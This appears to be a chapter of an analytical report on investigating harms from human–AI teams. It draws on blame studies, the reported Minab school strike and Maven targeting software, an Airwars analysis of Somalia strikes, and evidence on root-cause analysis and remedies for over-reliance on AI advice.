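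Later experiments suggest the opposite. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) reports four experiments with 1,045 people, comparing crashes caused by the human driver of a partly automated car with equivalent crashes caused by its software. Participants judged the software's crashes more harshly, blamed the automation and its creators more, and thought the victims should receive more compensation. *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) varied how hard a crash was to avoid. People took the difficulty into account, but blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers even in situations that were harder for a machine.

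The three studies conflict less than they seem to, because Liu and Du compared one party's mistake with the same mistake by the other, while the finding that machines are blamed less comes from cases where both failed. People may blame a machine heavily when it is the only culprit, but shift the blame to a human when there is one to blame. No single experiment has established this, and all the participants judged short written stories rather than evidence. But most harms involving human–AI teams include a human who could be blamed, so the 2020 result is probably more relevant to them.

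In real cases, people have wrongly blamed the automation as well as the human. In April 2021, a Tesla Model S left the road in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and burned, killing both men in it. A local constable said that nobody had been in the driver's seat, and news reports around the world linked the crash to Autopilot. The NTSB later found that Autopilot was off and that the owner had been driving; his home security camera had filmed him getting into the driver's seat. The board attributed the crash to his speed and loss of control while impaired by alcohol and sedating antihistamines. An investigator who accepted the first account would have looked for a fault in software that was not in use.

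Investigators can test their inquiry for either bias by giving one group of reviewers the real sequence of mistakes and another group the same sequence with the person and the software swapped. If the two groups rank the mistakes differently, the ranking depends partly on whether the person or the software made them.

### What each kind of inquiry is for

An inquiry's legal purpose can decide where it stops before anyone has seen the evidence. The table compares four kinds in the United States.

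| Inquiry | Purpose | Testimony | Use in court | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB safety investigation | Prevent another accident | The board can subpoena witnesses, who may refuse to incriminate themselves | Facts can be evidence, but civil suits for damages cannot use the board's report on the cause | Public report |
| Army command inquiry | Give a commander facts and recommendations | Superiors can order soldiers to answer, but not to incriminate themselves | Evidence can support discipline or prosecution | The command decides, subject to freedom-of-information law |
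| Disciplinary inquiry by a public employer | Decide whether an employee broke a rule | The employer can demand answers on pain of dismissal | Prosecutors cannot use answers given under that threat against the employee | Usually confidential |
| Criminal investigation | Decide whether someone committed a crime | A grand jury can compel witnesses, but a suspect may stay silent | Producing evidence for court is its purpose | Trials are public; files without charges may stay closed |

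A safety investigation can trace causes to institutions that nobody intends to punish. After the Uber crash, the NTSB criticised Arizona and made recommendations to a federal agency. A prosecutor examining the driver's conduct had no reason to study either one. However, the NTSB is not fully independent in practice, because it relies on the companies involved for technical help, as it did for the simulations of the Uber crash.

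Candour and publicity also conflict, so a single inquiry has to give up some of one or the other. The US Air Force deals with this by running two inquiries after serious crashes. One promises witnesses confidentiality, uses what they disclose only for safety, and keeps its full report private. The other collects evidence for a public report.

Command inquiries have advantages in military cases. The investigating officer can usually see classified records and order people to cooperate, while an outside body may be unable to do either. Command inquiries can also be quick. The Navy published a censored version of Fogarty's report on the Vincennes about seven weeks after the shootdown. Among other weaknesses, the report did not disclose that the ship had been in Iranian waters, a fact Admiral Crowe acknowledged in 1992. But it gave critics enough detail to dispute its reasoning.

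### The Minab inquiry

Nobody outside the US government can yet do that for the school strike in Minab, which reportedly resulted from an old target record that several reviews failed to correct. Most of this timeline comes from Cohen and The Straits Times. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) is the source for the 19 May statement, and Stewart and Ali are the source for the senators' letter.

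| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| First week of March | Analysts finish the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which indicate that US forces hit the school |
| March | A general from outside Central Command takes charge of an inquiry |
| April | The general submits a first version of the report to Central Command |
| 19 May | Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says the inquiry is "coming to an end" |
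| Early July | Nobody has ordered the third stage of the damage assessment |
| 13 July | More than two dozen senators ask for the findings within a week |
| Mid-October | Sources say that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers intend to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest |

In the third stage, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The stage does not assign fault, but it could have shown what the targeting staff's images contained, still one of the main uncertainties about the strike. Cohen's sources said that skipping this stage after a noteworthy strike was unprecedented. They also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the findings from the inquiry's interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used them.

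A US official told CNN, in explaining the government's position, that the inquiry replaced the third stage. The official said the two could not run at the same time because the strike needed a thorough investigation by people unconnected with any agency involved, and that the delay since April was necessary because the failures went back years and spanned several layers.

This is partly persuasive, because the DIA runs the target database that reportedly held the old classification and would have been reviewing its own record. That is a reason not to leave the whole inquiry to the DIA, but hardly one to do without its analysis of the images, which the general could have treated as evidence from an interested party. One of the sources said the two reviews could have run together. The same source suspected "damage control", because a third-stage review in 2025 had contradicted President Trump's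 claim that US strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. That history gives officials a motive, but it does not prove that anyone acted on it.

The inquiry's length alone is not suspicious, since the NTSB took twenty months over the Uber crash, which involved one car and one company. But the NTSB published a preliminary report of the basic facts after about ten weeks. The government has issued no comparable account of Minab, and in June President Trump still said "maybe it wasn't our missile". *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that some Pentagon staff had known within hours that the missile was American.

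Who received the report may matter more than the delay. Cooper ordered the inquiry, and the report went to his command. Bringing in a general from outside was a safeguard against Central Command investigating itself. However, the reported causes include the cuts to civilian-harm teams, which officials attribute to Hegseth, and the demand for a huge opening attack, which the Los Angeles Times attributes to the administration. Both decisions came from above Cooper. Investigators who report to Cooper can describe the effects of those decisions but are badly placed to judge them, so they have an institutional reason to stop at the database and the targeting staff.

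The latest statements add little. On 20 October, Hegseth said the investigation was continuing and the results would come when the time was right, according to *Хегсет* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. Officials had still not named the causes as of 22 November, after the elections, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), an item from the regional Russian news site 72news.ru that draws on The Atlantic.

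Congress may compel the Pentagon to release its final report. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion, but those 30 days do not begin while the Pentagon describes the inquiry as ongoing. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel release. The two chambers had yet to agree on a final bill in mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), which adds that Democrats were preparing to take control of both chambers and had promised intense oversight. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike does grave harm to civilians.

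### Port Shuaiba

Investigators can also avoid a question by defining their purpose narrowly. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. A US official told the Associated Press, in a report carried by WSOC-TV, that the Army's investigation was meant to establish the facts and circumstances, not to look for wrongdoing, which would have required a different approach. The investigators recommended no discipline.

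That is a legitimate purpose, and people may speak more freely when nobody is looking for a culprit. But according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, the report also says that "every effort was made to prevent injury and loss of life", which is a judgement about conduct. If investigators did not set out to examine misconduct, finding none is weak evidence that commanders did all they could. Soldiers who were there told reporters that the post lacked protection against drones and that intelligence had placed it on an Iranian target list. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, has asked Congress for an outside investigation.

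### What a single case leaves out

Even a perfect investigation of one harm cannot show whether an AI system makes harm more or less common. Suppose a hospital pharmacy makes 12 serious dosing errors in every 10,000 prescriptions. It installs a program that checks doses, and the total falls to eight. Five are errors of the old kind, and the program causes the other three by changing correct doses. An inquiry into any of those three would rightly name the program as a cause. Removing the program would have prevented that patient's injury, but it would also have allowed seven more errors of the old kind in every 10,000 prescriptions.

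A 2019 US raid in Syria shows the same limit. *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), describes how Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the attack on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound. The ground commander called in a strike. A passenger named Barakat lost an arm, and his two friends died. He says they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If both accounts of the vehicle are right, the detection was probably a cause of the deaths. But nobody can tell from this strike how many other people Maven's detections endangered or protected.

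### The Airwars analysis of Somalia

Shabibi compared US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when the military introduced Maven's image-recognition software at an airbase there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The ratios and the deaths per 100 strikes are calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
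|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

The Intercept's headline for the analysis, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate, but most of the rise came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 39 deaths per 100 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

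The change in the rate is also uncertain. It is based on about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the true risk had stayed the same, a difference at least this large between the two periods would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

The biggest confounder is a rule change in March 2017, when the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Commanders there no longer needed near certainty that a strike would spare civilians, and lower-ranking officers could approve attacks. General Thomas Waldhauser, who led US forces in Africa, said the looser rules let the military attack targets faster, according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. The change came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes about 15 months under the stricter rules, while the whole "after"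 period falls under the looser ones. The rule change alone could explain more strikes and more deaths per strike.

The counts also have limits. Airwars collects military statements, news reports, social media posts and documents obtained by journalists (The Intercept, 2020). Its summary page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents with fair or confirmed evidence. The minimums for the two periods in the analysis add up to 104 in only four years, so the analysis probably includes allegations with weaker evidence, unless Airwars has since revised its records. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria can also attribute other countries' attacks to the United States. But US forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths in Somalia, and relying on that number would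 almost certainly hide real harm.

The largest gap is that the Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used Maven. According to Airwars, the Pentagon first publicly linked the software to individual strikes in 2024, after attacks in Iraq. Many of the 153 later strikes may not have involved the software, which would make even a strong effect hard to see.

The analysis acknowledges other causes and claims only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm. The figures support that claim, so anyone who says that Maven protected civilians has the burden of proof. In the reply Bot Mutiny reports, Palantir praised its "superior technology" but gave no figures. There is also no good evidence that AI increased the harm. The results may have little bearing on Minab, because the software in Somalia recognised objects in drone video, while planners in 2026 used a much broader system to manage target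 lists.

A better study would compare places where crews received Maven with places where crews followed the same rules without it. Suppose deaths per 100 strikes rose from 39 to 52 with Maven and from 40 to 50 without it. The rules and other shared changes would account for about 10 of the 13 additional deaths, and the other three might be due to Maven. The Pentagon has the records for this comparison.

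Researchers would also have to decide what counts as an increase in harm. If software reduces deaths per strike by a third but lets commanders carry out twice as many strikes, total deaths rise by a third. Advocates and critics could then use the same figures and disagree about whether the software reduced harm.

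## Which changes make a repeat less likely?

The right change to make after an investigation depends on which part of the decision chain failed. A remedy aimed at the wrong part can cost as much as the right one and still leave the danger in place.

| What failed | Changes that address it | A change that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Correct the record, show its date, and block records older than a set age | Retraining the model |
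| Model | Retrain it on the cases it missed, or restrict it to conditions where it works | Telling operators to trust it less |
| Interface | Put the missing information beside the output | Retraining operators |
| Operator | Coaching, closer supervision or a sanction | A new screen, when peers manage well with the old one |
| Organisation: too little time or staff | Fewer cases per shift, more people, or a minimum time per case | Another check that nobody has time to do |
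| Organisation: no authority | Give the operator or an independent reviewer a veto | Better information for someone who cannot act on it |

In the invented railway example, a model graded a cracked rail as sound. The inspector's screen showed a green tick, with the ultrasound echoes behind a menu. Suppose the railway blames the inspector and sends all its inspectors on a course in reading echoes. The model misses cracks in 100 rails a year. Before the course, inspectors open the echoes for 50 of those rails and recognise the crack in 60% of them, so they catch 30. If the course raises that rate to 70%, they will catch 35. Putting the echoes beside the grade would let them catch 60 without any course, because they would see the echoes for all 100 rails.

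The course could also tell inspectors to open the menu every time. At ten seconds a rail, that would take two and a half hours for the 900 rails in a shift, so few inspectors would keep it up. A new screen wouldn't help either if a dirty probe had left a gap in the recording, because the screen would show the same gap.

### The action hierarchy

Safety specialists also rank remedies by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. Many hospitals use a version of the three-level action hierarchy from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The methotrexate case, where an AI model recommended a dangerous daily dose of a weekly drug, could have led to a change at any level.

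| Strength | Typical actions | Methotrexate example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Forcing functions, physical changes, simpler or standardised processes | The software refuses a daily order unless the doctor enters a diagnosis that requires one |
| Medium | Checklists, software changes, more staff, fewer distractions | The software fills in "weekly" as the default |
| Weak | Training, warnings, reminders | The hospital emails doctors about the danger of daily doses |

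A forcing function is a design that blocks an unsafe action, either entirely or until the person has done something else. It works even if a doctor is tired, is new or hasn't read the email warning about the hazard.

Hospitals seldom recommend changes that make a repeat less likely. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, collected 4,579 recommendations from ten studies of hospitals' own investigations. They rated 223 as strong, which is 5 percent of the total and 7 percent of those that fitted the hierarchy used for rating. Only 16 were forcing functions, and 17 were to add staff or reduce workload.

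Individual studies have had similar results. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 analyses from an American academic medical centre. Training was the most common kind of solution, at 20 percent, and reinforcing an existing policy made up another 15 percent. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) examined two years of reports from 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong and found mostly weak recommendations. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* (2024) looked at a less formal kind of report and rated most of the proposals weak, vague or lacking any specific action.

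One reason may be that investigators have methods for finding causes but not for choosing remedies. None of the studies that Lea and colleagues reviewed described a tool for using the causes to choose remedies. Some hospitals also had to finish within 30 to 60 days, which is enough time to arrange training but rarely enough to redesign a device. In *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), Peerally and colleagues add that investigations confined to one hospital are poorly suited to fixing problems that many hospitals share. For example, a hospital that buys its diagnostic software can quickly train its doctors, but only the supplier can change the model.

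The hierarchy ranks types of action, so an action it rates as strong can still address the wrong cause. Some of its rankings are debatable. For example, it rates visible involvement by leaders as strong, although a director's visit to a ward doesn't remove any hazard by itself.

### Does root-cause analysis prevent recurrence?

There is little evidence that root-cause analysis makes a repeat less likely. Lea and colleagues found little to show that hospital investigations or their recommendations make care safer, and the studies they reviewed did not fully report whether events recurred. Kellogg and colleagues found that several types of event kept happening at the same medical centre despite repeated analyses. That counts against the analyses, though the events might have been more frequent without them. *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients*, published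 in 2026, notes that researchers still question whether the method prevents repeats, although international guidance still recommends it.

It is hard to tell whether a change prevented a repeat, partly because serious events are rare. Suppose a hospital operates on the wrong side of a patient once every five years on average. If it investigates one such case and changes nothing, it still has a 67 percent chance of going two years without another. Its managers could easily take those two years as proof that the investigation worked.

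Pooling many investigations gives a better test. Investigators of suicides on the Department of Veterans Affairs' psychiatric wards had repeatedly identified dangerous fixtures, and the department introduced a checklist for finding and removing them. Watts, Young-Xu and colleagues (2012) found that the suicide rate then fell from 2.64 to 0.87 per 100,000 admissions. The study had no control group, so other improvements in care may explain some of the fall. But the remedy was a physical change near the top of the hierarchy, and the department applied it in all its hospitals, not only those where a patient had died.

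No comparable evidence exists for human–AI teams. The closest evidence comes from experiments that test specific remedies for over-reliance, usually for about an hour.

### Explanations and confidence scores

In the 2026 trial described earlier, cues about the accuracy of ChatGPT's advice raised physicians' scores. This is one of the more encouraging results, but the cues have to be right. A display that marks a wrong answer as reliable could do more damage than no display.

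Adding explanations to a model's answers has had mixed results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them more likely to rely on the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources and contradictions within the explanation both reduced reliance on wrong answers.

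Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of AI predictions on 457 American hospital clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some received predictions from a model deliberately biased towards, for example, diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used. In the biased cases, these areas were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

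| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73 percent |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost with the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. They showed clinicians which areas the model had relied on, but the clinicians still had to work out why those were the wrong areas.

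Explanations seem to help when they make checking easier than doing the task again. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. How much they over-relied on it depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much they could earn by being right. A targeting officer who sees only "IRGC facility, confidence high" has to redo the analysis to check it. Showing last week's photograph beside the old one would let the officer check it at a glance.

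Showing the system's confidence has a similar weakness. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's reliability on each case, but did not make their decisions more accurate. To make better decisions, people also need information that the model lacks. Plain words may work better than numbers for the public. In an experiment with 404 people, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that when medical answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", readers agreed with the system less often and answered more accurately.

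### Deciding first and forced checks

If an operator records her own judgement before she sees the machine's, the machine cannot influence that judgement. It is less clear whether this improves the final decision. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared both orders in a trial with 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent on average, and those who gave their own first scored 82 percent. The difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians with only ordinary reference material scored 75 percent.

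In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system. Those who had to record their own answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. This reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Recording a first answer did not lengthen the task, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to make people think before accepting advice. Participants had to ask for the advice, wait for it, or decide before seeing it. Across 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest. A manager who chooses software by asking staff what they like may therefore reject the safer version. Waiting also slows the work, since a 30-second delay per scan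 would add 50 minutes to a list of 100 scans.

A block, the firmest kind of check, can prevent risky prescriptions but can also delay treatment that patients need. In a trial in American hospitals, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested software that stopped doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can make it cause bleeding. Doctors who were blocked gave up the order 57 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent in the comparison group. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

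Forcing functions need an override for exceptional cases. Using it should take some effort, such as a call to a pharmacist, because doctors will soon learn to click through a box that says "override".

### What changed in Maven after Minab

Since the strike on the school, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting. The software now re-examines the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more public sources on where civilians are and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new tools look for facts that would disqualify a target and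 have caught some anomalies.

There is a good case for these changes because software can search public sources for 1,000 sites in the time a person needs for a few. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that some targeting experts favour comparing targets with public maps and having a person review any discrepancy. If some staff already expected Maven to catch outdated records, adding that function would also make it do what they expected.

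How much the changes help depends on which data the checker uses and what people do once they have the checker. Suppose ten buildings on a list of 1,000 are civilian, and staff working alone find six of them. A checker that uses new images and public maps finds eight of the ten, while one that uses only the old records finds two. If the staff and the software miss buildings independently of each other, the number of civilian buildings left on the list falls from four with staff alone to an average of 0.8 with the first checker and 3.2 with the second.

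| | Staff keep doing their own checks | Staff leave checking to the software |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 4 | – |
| Checker with new sources | 0.8 | 2 |
| Checker with only the old records | 3.2 | 8 |

In this example, the checker with new sources reduces errors even if staff become complacent. The checker with old records reduces errors slightly if staff stay alert, but doubles them if staff become complacent. This is why Central Command's addition of public sources matters. Those sources can also be incomplete or out of date, though, especially for a closed military area, and may not show a school that opened last month.

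False alarms are another problem. If the checker also flags 5 percent of the 990 genuine targets, staff will receive about 58 flags, only eight of them correct. Resolving them all at half an hour each would take 29 hours. Under pressure, staff may start dismissing flags, as the pilots of the VIP jet dismissed a warning light.

Something like this may have happened before the Minab strike, when commanders reportedly set aside warnings about stale data. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's reporting that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, and that analysts had updated information on mobile and more threatening targets first, leaving fixed sites such as the school largely unverified. If that account is right, the military had a warning, and adding better warnings would repeat a remedy that has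 failed once.

A forcing function would instead keep a fixed target off the strike list until somebody had attached a recent image and recorded what it showed. A commander who wanted to release the target without a recent image would need an officer outside the team that proposed it to agree. Unlike the reported changes to Maven, this would change who has a veto. The Pentagon says that Maven does not remove targets itself, so a flagged building stays on the list unless a person takes it off. The delay would be dangerous if the target were a missile launcher about to fire, but the rule would apply only to fixed targets such as buildings, which will still be there the next day.

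More reviewers could also help if they have time and new information. Officials later refilled a few of the positions they had cut from Central Command's civilian-harm team, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

None of this corrects the old records. The Yeshiva World reports that Maven cannot change the authoritative databases, so an error it catches for one operation may return in the next. Correcting the records at the source is slow. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff set out to update several thousand old targets there, and the critical ones took more than a year, according to the Los Angeles Times. Planners could have started updating the Iran targets well before February 2026, but they could not have done that work in the few days they reportedly had to finish the list.

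Some defence officials and experts privately warn that the chance of another Minab remains high, according to 72news.ru, which also relays Bloomberg. Central Command could test this by adding former military buildings now in civilian use to a practice list, without telling the staff, and counting how many pass every review. The number of anomalies Maven has caught since the strike can't show how likely a repeat is, because nobody knows how many it missed.
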